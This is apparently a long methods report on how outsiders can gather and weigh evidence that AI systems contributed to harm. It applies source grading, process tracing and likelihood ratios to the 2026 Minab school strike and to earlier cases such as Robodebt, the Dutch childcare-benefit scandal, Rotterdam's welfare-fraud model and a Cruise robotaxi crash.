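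An investigator who finds a social media video of a robotaxi speeding past a school first judges whether it is relevant, looks genuine and is likely to disappear. To use it in court, the investigator needs to save at least the web address, the page's source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. OHCHR also recommends saving the video file, its upload details, any relevant comments, and the name of the person who collected it.

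The investigator should then calculate a *hash value*, a short code that software derives from the contents of a file. If anyone later alters even one frame of the video, the code will no longer match. A matching code is evidence that nobody has changed the file since collection, but a video that was already fake when collected will also match.

Analysts work on duplicates and leave the original untouched. A *chain of custody* records where the evidence has been, who handled it and why. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* advises that a court may admit evidence without a perfect chain, but that judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one.

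Verification compares the source, the file and the content. For the robotaxi video, an investigator would check whether the account's other posts come from the same city, whether the file shows signs of editing, and whether the street and the shadows fit the claimed place and time. Platforms often convert videos when users upload them, so a file's creation date may be the date of conversion rather than the date of filming. The investigator should call the earliest copy they find the "first copy found online", because people may have shared the video privately before that.

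Chatbot conversations need particular care because anyone can edit a chatbot's answer in a browser and take a convincing screenshot. A full export from the user's account is harder to fake, especially if an independent expert watches the user download it and calculates the file's hash on the spot.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) shows the protocol in use when access to evidence was limited. Iran repeatedly shut down the internet, so the investigators had only intermittent access to Iranian websites. They still preserved most of the online material they relied on and reviewed hundreds of pieces of footage. They also stated that they could not verify the location of one video of armed security forces.

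### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence services give each report two grades, one for the source's reliability and one for the information's credibility, because reliable people sometimes pass on rumours and liars sometimes tell the truth. The system began in British naval intelligence during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. The labels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable edition of the system.

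| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer who has given a journalist accurate information several times now passes on an office rumour that the model ranks patients by how profitable they are. Her report might be rated B4, because the source is good but the claim is doubtful. An unknown account then posts that the insurer replaced its model on 3 March, and a dated notice from the supplier confirms it. That post would be rated F1, where F means that the source's reliability is unknown, not that it is poor.

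In practice, analysts often don't keep the two grades separate. They reportedly give most sources a B2, which sounds positive without committing them to much. "Usually reliable" also has no agreed meaning, so one analyst may take it to mean 60 per cent of the time and another 90.

Grades also do not measure relevance. An A1 report that the insurer bought prediction software is excellent evidence of the purchase, but it does not help establish whether reviewers open the charts. An investigator needs a likelihood ratio to measure relevance.

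### Straws, hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists sort evidence with four tests, based on whether a claim needs the evidence to survive and whether the evidence is enough to confirm it. The categories came from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) set them out in a form that researchers now use widely.

Likelihood ratios turn these yes-or-no questions into matters of degree. The figures in the table are invented, and each claim starts with a probability of 50 per cent. The last two columns show the likelihood ratio, with the new probability in brackets.

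| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Evidence found | Evidence absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 (60%) | 0.67 (40%) |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 2 (66%) | 0.04 (4%) |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 (95%) | 0.81 (45%) |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 (99%) | 0.05 (5%) |

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that slightly favours one explanation. For example, an insurer might advertise for data scientists a few months before its denials rise. That fits the claim that it uses a model to deny care, but insurers hire data scientists for many other reasons.

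A *hoop test* is one that a true claim should pass. If driver-assistance software made a Tesla stop in live traffic, the software must have been on. A reliable log showing it was off would almost eliminate the claim, but one showing it was on proves much less, since the driver could have pressed the brake.

A *smoking gun* is evidence that would rarely exist unless the claim were true, such as an authentic email in which a manager orders the insurer's reviewers to stop payment on the predicted day regardless of what is in the chart. Few managers would put that order in writing even if it was the policy, so failing to find such an email is very weak evidence that the policy didn't exist.

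A *doubly decisive* test can either confirm an explanation or rule it out. For example, a complete log of the Tesla's commands would show whether the software ordered the stop or only the driver braked. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate public programmes, warns that such evidence is rarely available in practice. Outsiders have it even less often, because the best examples tend to be in the operator's records.

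An operator's statement that it found no evidence is informative only if its search could have found some. The US military said it had "no indication" that AI was used in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. But according to Airwars, the military's reviews have not examined targeting technology, so the statement is about equally likely whether or not AI was used (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

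Collier warned against applying the four categories too rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommended combining them with the newer probabilistic methods. He also pointed to research on rival explanations that can both be true. Evidence that cost targets shortened patients' stays doesn't rule out the insurer's model as a cause, because managers may have used the model to set the targets.

### When three reports are really one

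Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an army used AI to choose the target of a particular strike. Three newspapers then report that it did, and each report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
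| One report | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Two independent reports | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Three independent reports | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| Three reports from the same official | 5 to 9 | 36% |

If three newspapers all spoke to the same official, the second and third articles show only that the official repeated the story. A reader who counts the articles separately will think the evidence for the claim is clear and convincing when the claim is still more likely false than true.

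Many cases fall in between. The second newspaper might hear the story from the first newspaper's official, then ask another official to confirm it. Suppose the second official would confirm a true story 80 per cent of the time, but would confirm a false one 40 per cent of the time because it is already in print. The confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 5, and raises the probability that the story is true from 36 to 53 per cent.

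Even a small chance that several reports share a source should greatly reduce confidence in them. Suppose a source would tell a journalist that AI was involved 50 per cent of the time if it was and 10 per cent of the time if it wasn't, which gives the same ratio of 5. If AI wasn't involved, three independent sources would all say it was only once in 1,000 times, but a single official speaking to three newspapers would produce the same three reports one time in ten. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the newspapers relied on one official, their reports raise the probability of AI involvement to only 62 per cent, compared with 93 per cent if the sources were certainly independent.

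Journalists protect their sources, so readers can seldom be certain that reports are independent. They can still look for a common origin.

1. Note where each report says it got its information, and remove any that merely cites another.
2. Put the rest in order of date, and find where each detail first appeared.
3. Look for shared mistakes. Three newspapers may all report a true date correctly, but if they all give the same wrong one, they probably copied it from somewhere.
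4. Ask the journalists whether their source saw the event, and whether that person has spoken to other outlets. They may be able to answer without giving a name.
5. Check for shared data. Two analysts who study the same satellite image will both be wrong if its timestamp is wrong.
6. Count the origins that remain, not the publications.

Sometimes a chain of citations leads back to its original source. For example, a blog alleges that a chatbot caused a death, an incident database records the allegation, and a newspaper cites the database. The blog then links to the newspaper as confirmation. The *Berkeley Protocol* lists such *circular reporting* among the risks of online evidence.

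OHCHR advises investigators to corroborate each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources, but accepts one when the original source is reliable and first-hand. That one source can be the investigator's own observation, such as scars consistent with an account of torture. A different kind of evidence is often worth more than another interview. After an attack, for example, three neighbours might have heard the same rumour, but the rumour can't have changed a hospital record made that night.

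### Objections

Critics of these calculations object that nobody knows whether a newspaper report has a likelihood ratio of 5. Three independent reports would raise the probability from 10 per cent to only 47 per cent if the true ratio is 2, but to 99 per cent if it is 10. Writing "93 per cent" in a report would hide this uncertainty.

In *A Seminal Achievement*, his review of a book on the subject, Bennett (2022) answers that people who infer causes from cases have to make these judgements anyway, and that the calculation makes them visible. He also accepts that researchers can use the logic informally. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) treat the probabilities as rational degrees of belief based on limited information, not as measured frequencies.

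Their defence works best when investigators publish a range and show what would change the answer. Here the range runs from 47 to 99 per cent, so the three reports justify an inquiry but not a confident accusation. The calculation also shows that finding out whether the newspapers share a source matters more than arguing about whether each report deserves a 4 or a 6.

A low threshold of proof can spread false accusations. If a newspaper publishes every allegation it considers 40 per cent likely, and its estimates are accurate, about six in ten will be false. Readers may also miss the qualifications, and headlines may omit them, as some did in coverage of the Kargu-2 drone.

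OHCHR tells commissions to state and explain their standard of proof in their reports. This helps, but the people a commission names can still lose their reputations before any trial. Investigators can reduce the damage by asking the accused to respond before publication and by naming the organisation when they have no evidence against an individual. They can also call weaker allegations "leads" and reserve "finding" for claims that meet the standard.

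A high standard of proof can reward secrecy. If a court demands 90 per cent certainty and outsiders can reach only 70 per cent without the operator's logs, the operator can avoid an adverse finding by withholding them. Legal presumptions against parties that withhold evidence reduce this advantage. So does setting a low standard for opening the records and a higher one for punishing anyone. OHCHR goes further and allows a commission's standard of proof to depend on the information it can obtain.

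If courts lower the criminal standard of proof because an army hides its logs, they could convict a junior officer who has no power to release them. It is fairer to lower the threshold for measures against the operator itself, such as an inquiry or an order to disclose the logs.

The Iran investigation concerned a government, not an AI system, but it shows that investigators can sometimes reach findings despite secrecy. According to the UN Human Rights Council, Iran refused the investigators entry and answered only 12 of their 44 letters, without supplying the underlying information they requested. The investigators still conducted more than 400 interviews, studied satellite images and weapons, and reached findings on the "reasonable grounds" standard. For the protests that began in December 2025, three months before the investigators' mandate was due to end, they reported only "credible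 allegations" of serious crimes. They also listed subjects on which they did not yet have enough information to reach a conclusion.

### What each method can usually prove

The table gives a rough judgement of what each method can prove about an AI system on its own. A method can prove more than this when used well and will prove less when used carelessly. The last column names the claim each threshold applies to, because the same evidence may clearly prove an injury but offer little proof of its cause. No method available to outsiders usually proves beyond reasonable doubt that the AI system contributed to an injury.

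| Method | Harm | Involvement | Contribution | Pattern | Threshold it can usually meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony from affected people | Strong | Weak, unless they saw the output | Weak | Weak | Balance of probabilities for harm |
| Medical examination | Strong | None | Weak | None | Clear and convincing for the injury |
| Pooled user records | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong among those who contributed | Balance of probabilities for how the system treated them |
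| Tests from outside | Weak | Moderate | Weak for a past case | Strong for the version tested | Clear and convincing for how that version behaves |
| Population statistics | Strong for totals | None | Weak without a good comparison | Moderate | Balance of probabilities for a rise in harm, reasonable grounds at most for its cause |
| Leaks and insiders | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Reasonable grounds for involvement from anonymous sources, balance of probabilities with authentic documents |
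| Satellite images and wreckage | Strong | Weak | Very weak | Weak | Clear and convincing for what was hit and by which weapon |
| Data from a recovered device | Moderate | Strong | Strong if the log is complete | None from one device | Clear and convincing for what the software did |
| Incident databases | Leads only | Leads only | Weak | Weak without a denominator | Enough to open an inquiry |
| Mandatory reports | Moderate | Strong | Weak without an investigation | Strong if the number of uses is known | Balance of probabilities for involvement |

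## The Minab school strike: each kind of evidence applied to one case

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Within weeks, outsiders had good evidence of what hit the school and who fired it, but nine months later it is still much less certain whether AI helped make the school a target.

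### What hit the school

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, places the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Phone records could confirm when the parents got those calls, so this part of the testimony should be easy to check.

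The school stands next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building used to belong to the base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the two became separate between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Planet Labs' later restrictions on images of Iran did not affect this evidence, because they applied only to images taken on or after 9 March 2026.

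The images are strong evidence that the building had looked like a school for about a decade. They don't show whether anyone who approved the strike had seen a recent image.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, but three pieces of evidence contradicted him. Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, geolocated a video of an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base that day. Munitions experts who examined images of fragments for NBC News and CNN found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. News organisations reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible.

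The video shows a missile hitting the base, which proves that the United States was attacking that block but not that it hit the school. A Tomahawk fragment from inside the school would be nearly conclusive, but one found near the fence could have come from the missile that hit the base. The preliminary finding is stronger evidence because it concerns the school itself and the military had no motive to invent it.

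It is hard to believe that the Americans aimed at the base and missed by chance, because at least two missiles reportedly hit the school compound. Just Security counts three hits. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter that relays a Bloomberg investigation, gives two. If one Tomahawk in 50 strayed far enough to hit the building next door, two missiles would both do so by chance at most once in 2,500 pairs, whereas a wrong entry in a target list would send every missile to the same wrong place.

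### How many people died

In March, the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a legal non-profit, put the death toll at 175 or more. That month Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, put it at more than 168, according to GICJ. Just Security reports at least 165 deaths. The mission's report in September gave at least 156, as Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) notes. About 120 of the dead were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), while Erfan reports at least 123 children killed.

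These figures are probably less independent than they look. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) attributes its figure of more than 150 to Iranian officials. But the mission's figure fell between March and September, which suggests that the mission did some checking of its own. It may have left out deaths it could not confirm, or found duplicate names in early lists.

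A list of names, matched against the school register, hospital records and graves, would settle the death toll. The disagreement has little effect on the rest of the case, because the strike was a massacre of children even by the lowest count.

### How AI became a suspect

In mid-March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the Minab attack as a war crime. The letter is evidence only of what the lawmakers suspected. The military has acknowledged in general terms that it used AI tools in the war, which makes it more likely that it used them in any one strike but does not establish that it used them at Minab.

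*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described the letter and gave the first detailed argument against blaming AI. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the naval base would have been a *deliberate target*, one that analysts choose in advance, and was probably on a list the United States had built up over decades. Military lawyers review that list. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers check the targets again, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison here.

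On this account, analysts failed to notice the new walls and the separate entrance, and either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers.

Much of this evidence describes how such strikes normally work. Sources who say what reviewers "would have" done may know the procedure well without knowing what happened to this target. The only person Albergotti quotes by name, Jack Shanahan, was the founding director of Project Maven and so has some reason to defend the technology. He also warned, however, that people could come to rely on it too much.

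The article also explains why it was reasonable to suspect that AI was involved. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, can suggest targets and help staff rank them and match them with weapons. It cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. In June the Russian state broadcaster RT published *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, which attributed the headline's statement to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The headline presents the use of AI in the strike as a fact. A supplier can say what its terms allow without knowing whether a customer used its product on a particular day, so the statement is almost no evidence that AI was used.

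### An inquiry that stayed secret

The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March. On 27 March the UN's human rights chief urged Washington to finish it, as Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike* (2026) reported. By 19 June it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That month Trump cited an investigation when he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

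On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike and that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. In mid-September the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted responsibility. By early December there was still no sign that it had published them.

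Outsiders know that this record exists, so the Pentagon cannot get the benefit of the doubt given to an operator that may never have checked. Trump's remark was also a selective release. He shared the conclusion that the strike was a mistake, which helped the government, but the public could not read the rest.

The Pentagon's secrecy is still very weak evidence that software contributed to the strike. A finding that analysts missed a school visible in public satellite images would embarrass the Pentagon nearly as much as a finding that Maven was at fault. Suppose the Pentagon would withhold the findings 90 per cent of the time if software had contributed, and 85 per cent of the time if only people had. The likelihood ratio is then 90/85, or about 1.06.

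### The UN mission's finding

The UN mission published its report (A/HRC/63/61) on 17 September. In paragraph 126 it concludes, on the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", that in this strike the US committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The mission says it had neither US replies to its requests for information nor a full public account of the Pentagon's investigation. The report as a whole drew on interviews with 73 people inside and outside Iran, according to the Associated Press.

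The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to AsiaOne, it also found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

The choice of crime matters because the evidence about intent is thin. Before the report, Just Security argued that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct attacks at civilian objects *intentionally*. An officer who believed the school was a military building would lack that intent. The mission relied instead on recklessness, finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and went ahead anyway.

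That awareness is the hardest part to prove from outside. Satellite images show that officers could have known about the school, and the failure to check suggests carelessness, but the best evidence of whether anyone was aware of the risk is in the targeting file. A warning in the file that the data were old would make the mission's finding much stronger. If every document described an ordinary naval building, the mistake would look more like negligence.

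Lawyers have criticised the reasoning. One, writing on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the war crimes analysis unconvincing but has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

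Critics might also question the mission's neutrality, because by 4 March, four days after the strike, it had already condemned the US and Israeli attacks as contrary to the UN Charter (Le Poidevin, 2026). But it condemned Iran's retaliation too, and its September report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to portray as Tehran's ally. The mission also cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

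Paragraph 126 does not mention AI, and the finding doesn't depend on whether AI was used. A state has the same duty to verify a target whether an analyst or a program proposed it. The finding is therefore not evidence for or against AI involvement.

### What officials told Bloomberg

Also in September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan, the officials said the strike resulted partly from flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, overreliance on AI, and staffing cuts that had weakened an office that works to protect civilians. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven and adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

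Both headlines overstate the findings they describe. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, and according to the French one, the strike originated with Palantir's AI. In the text of both articles, AI is one of several contributing factors. The two articles also count as a single source, since both rely on Bloomberg, which relied on people from one review.

Those people were in a better position than most of Albergotti's sources, because reviewers can interview staff and read the targeting file. But they are anonymous, and nobody outside can check what they said against the review. They may also have had motives for saying it. An official who opposed the staffing cuts would want the public to hear about the cuts, and blaming software can take attention away from the officers who approved the target.

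Bloomberg also reportedly heard that Maven had recommended the site and that nobody flagged the old data. If a document confirmed this, it would be the most important detail in the case, because it would show that the decision began with the software. Palantir reportedly replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. That may well be true, but Maven could still have helped cause the strike by passing on someone else's error.

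### Whether the two accounts conflict

The March and September accounts agree about the original error. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the US military, still classified the school as part of the base. The accounts mostly differ on what happened next, and together with Just Security's analysis they suggest this sequence:

1. The DIA classified the building as military, which was correct before the separation.
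2. Nobody corrected the entry after the building became a school.
3. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the old entry to create coordinates for the strike.
4. Maven may have presented the target without any warning about the age of the data.
5. Reviewers approved it, perhaps because they assumed that the system or somebody else had checked.

Albergotti's sources mainly explained the first two steps, in which people made the mistake, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it later. Just Security had raised this possibility before Bloomberg's report, suggesting that software could give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence", although officials at the time thought an AI error unlikely.

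Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong", which can't be right if overreliance on Maven contributed to the strike. His argument that better use of AI might have prevented the strike is stronger, because it could be true even if overreliance did contribute. The Pentagon could have relied too much on software that listed targets and too little on software that compares images.

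The UN mission's finding about a commander complicates both accounts. Albergotti reported that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites already on a list. If the Americans were pursuing a person they thought was in Minab that morning, the strike was less like a routine attack on a listed building, which weakens his argument that AI had little part in it. But the commander may instead have been an additional reason to hit a building already on the list. A record of when the school became a target, and who or what proposed it, would show which explanation is right.

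### Grading the four claims

*Harm* is beyond serious dispute, given the dead, the ruined building and the accounts of the attack. Only the exact toll is uncertain. The evidence that American missiles caused the harm is strong enough for a civil court, and probably for the clear and convincing standard. The launch records of the US ships that fired that morning would remove the remaining doubt and show how many missiles hit the school.

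*Involvement* is more likely than not. Maven is the Pentagon's standard targeting software, so the base rate is high, and people from the review said staff relied on it. But the evidence specific to this strike comes from one group of anonymous officials, and alone it would justify only "reasonable grounds to believe". Maven's log for the target would settle the question, since it should show when the entry appeared, which data it came from and who opened it.

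*Contribution* is a serious allegation that outsiders have not proved. An old entry in a target list is weak evidence that software was at fault, because people can make that mistake without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

Even if staff relied too much on Maven, the strike might have happened without it. Suppose that careful reviewers would catch 30 of every 100 outdated entries like this one, and that reviewers who lean on Maven would catch 10. The careful reviewers would miss 70 and the others 90, so Maven would account for 20 of the 90 mistakes, or 22 per cent. If careful reviewers would catch 80 and the others 20, Maven would account for 60 of 80, or 75 per cent. The probability that the strike depended on Maven could be well below or well above one half, depending on how good the reviewers were without it.

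The targeting file would show whether anyone looked at a current image and how long each check took. The Pentagon could have analysts check a sample of old target entries without Maven and count how many errors they catch, to find out what careful reviewers would have done. The interviews from its investigation may show what reviewers believed the software had already checked.

*Pattern* is unproven, because one strike cannot establish a rate. The UN mission also made a finding about an attack on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day, but Central Command denies responsibility for that strike, and the mission criticised the choice of a weapon that scatters metal pellets over a wide area, not an outdated database. To estimate how often Maven passes on old errors, investigators would need the full list of targets it handled in the war, with the date when someone last verified each one. They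 would also need the same dates for targets that staff prepared without Maven.

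## Cases in which the records were later opened

Nobody outside the US government can yet check the accounts of the Minab strike against the targeting file. In other disputes, the records became available through lawsuits, a public inquiry, regulators and, in one case, a city's mistake. Outsiders had already reached a view in each dispute, so the records can be used to test the outsiders' methods.

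### US air strikes in Iraq and Syria

The case of American airstrikes against the Islamic State group tests only testimony and fieldwork, because AI was not the issue in the strikes. From 2014, residents, journalists and groups such as Airwars reported that the bombs were killing civilians. The military judged most of the allegations it reviewed "noncredible". The New York Times began requesting the military's internal assessments in March 2017, later sued for them, and eventually received 1,311 of at least 2,866. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) compared them with what reporters found at nearly 100 sites.

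On 6 January 2017 a strike hit the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul, and news outlets reported it had hit three families. The military rejected the allegation after reviewing 82 seconds of video. Survivors' accounts, photographs and other footage showed that 16 civilians had died, and the Pentagon accepted this in September 2020.

Military reviewers visited a strike site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. As at Barisha, they seldom questioned witnesses before judging a claim "not credible". One officer closed a case about a bombed funeral because the logs showed no strike near the closest cemetery, but the mourners had gathered at the family's house, where 11 people died.

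Witnesses got some details wrong. After a strike in East Mosul in April 2015, one correctly said that three bombs had hit an electricity substation. But he also said that the third had landed 15 minutes after the second and had not exploded, which did not match the military's imagery. Reviewers rejected the allegation because of such discrepancies, then accepted it after the newspaper told them that at least 18 civilians had died.

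About 37 per cent of the allegations the military accepted came from earlier on-the-ground investigations by journalists or other organisations. In those cases the official death tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the rest, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged. This agreement confirms less than it seems to, because reviewers who never visited a site may have adopted the outsiders' count.

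The files were much more useful for explaining why the strikes happened. In West Mosul, neighbours knew that a bombed car had carried a couple and their two children, but they could not have known that an air-support coordinator was looking for a dark, armoured car bomb and had mistaken the family's Opel for it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software, which did not use machine learning, divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

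Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Her yearly income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that she failed to report $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

Anyone with payslips could redo this calculation. The same rule applied to everyone, so one example was enough to show that it would fail for people with irregular work. Legal centres saw many such clients, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept the practice until November 2019. Ministers defended the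 debts, and the Goulburn Post reported that the later inquiry found one of them had cited accuracy statistics "which he knew could not be right".

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, obtained internal documents and reported in July 2023. It confirmed that averaging produced inaccurate results. It also uncovered legal advice, missed by outsiders, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". Another department had received this advice in November 2014, before the scheme began (LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts the episode). The commissioner's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

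Officials chose the rule used in the Robodebt scheme, although the nickname suggests that a robot was to blame. A clerk could have applied the rule by hand, but automation let the government apply it to a huge number of people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

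The Dutch tax office wrongly treated many parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters, and sometimes demanded thousands of euros back. In April 2017 the Dutch data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office was recording the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in spreadsheets. The source also suspected that the office checked people more often if they were not solely Dutch. In July the tax office replied that it had no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check.

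In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, inspected the office's systems, took statements from staff and published its findings in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In May 2018 the office still held second nationalities for 1.4 million people. The office also used a self-learning model that scored each application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was incorrect, and staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch.

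The source was therefore right about the records and the use of nationality, but partly wrong about who was affected. The model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also had another nationality.

Staff also searched by nationality independently of the model. In July 2013 the office ordered a monthly count of applications by nationality, and in 2014, after a fraud tip, it pulled the data of 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed these searches. The regulator could not establish how often the monthly count ran, because an employee said he had deleted the queries to comply with privacy rules.

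In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the model only selected applications for checking. Officials decided what parents had to repay, and under their strict reading of the law, a parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole benefit. The title of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) could give readers the impression that software caused the scandal, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports considers the extent of the model's role unclear.

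The evidence of a pattern is stronger. According to Equinet, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights opened its own investigation after several dozen complaints in early 2021. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the institute analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks. Because the data included every application, the institute could calculate selection rates, which the complainants could not. But the result covers the whole selection process, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the model.

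### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated the 1,000 highest-ranked recipients each year, on average. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, a joint investigation with the broadcaster VPRO, used source code and documents to report that the city had investigated thousands of people this way and ended the benefits of hundreds.

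The model's 315 inputs included language skills, mental health history and case workers' comments on people's appearance. These inputs were a good reason to suspect discrimination, but a list of inputs cannot show how much each one changes a score. To measure that, the journalists needed the trained model, which the city gave them after a year of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. When the journalists opened the charts' source code, they found rows of real data that the city had included by accident. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) calls this a stroke of luck.

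The journalists tested the effect of gender by scoring everyone in the dataset twice, once as a man and once as a woman. They tested all 315 inputs this way and found that women, young people, parents and people short of money got higher scores. Two of their invented profiles, a struggling mother and a migrant man, scored higher still if they spoke poor Dutch.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection at identifying violations. An outside expert who looked at the model's performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". These descriptions are closer than they sound. If checking 100 people chosen at random would find violations in 20 cases, checking 100 people chosen by the model would find them in 30, and the other 70 people would still face an investigation that found no violation.

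The journalists could not show whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, because Rotterdam withheld the investigation results for each group. They had only the training data, which did not represent welfare recipients as a whole. The city had written code to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but said it had never run that code. It said other internal checks had found bias that it could not remove. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists obtained it.

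### The Cruise robotaxi crash

Late on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The first news stories blamed the robotaxi for the collision, and neither they nor the fire department's statement mentioned the Nissan. This time outsiders had blamed an AI system for something a person did, and within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that proved the Nissan had hit her first.

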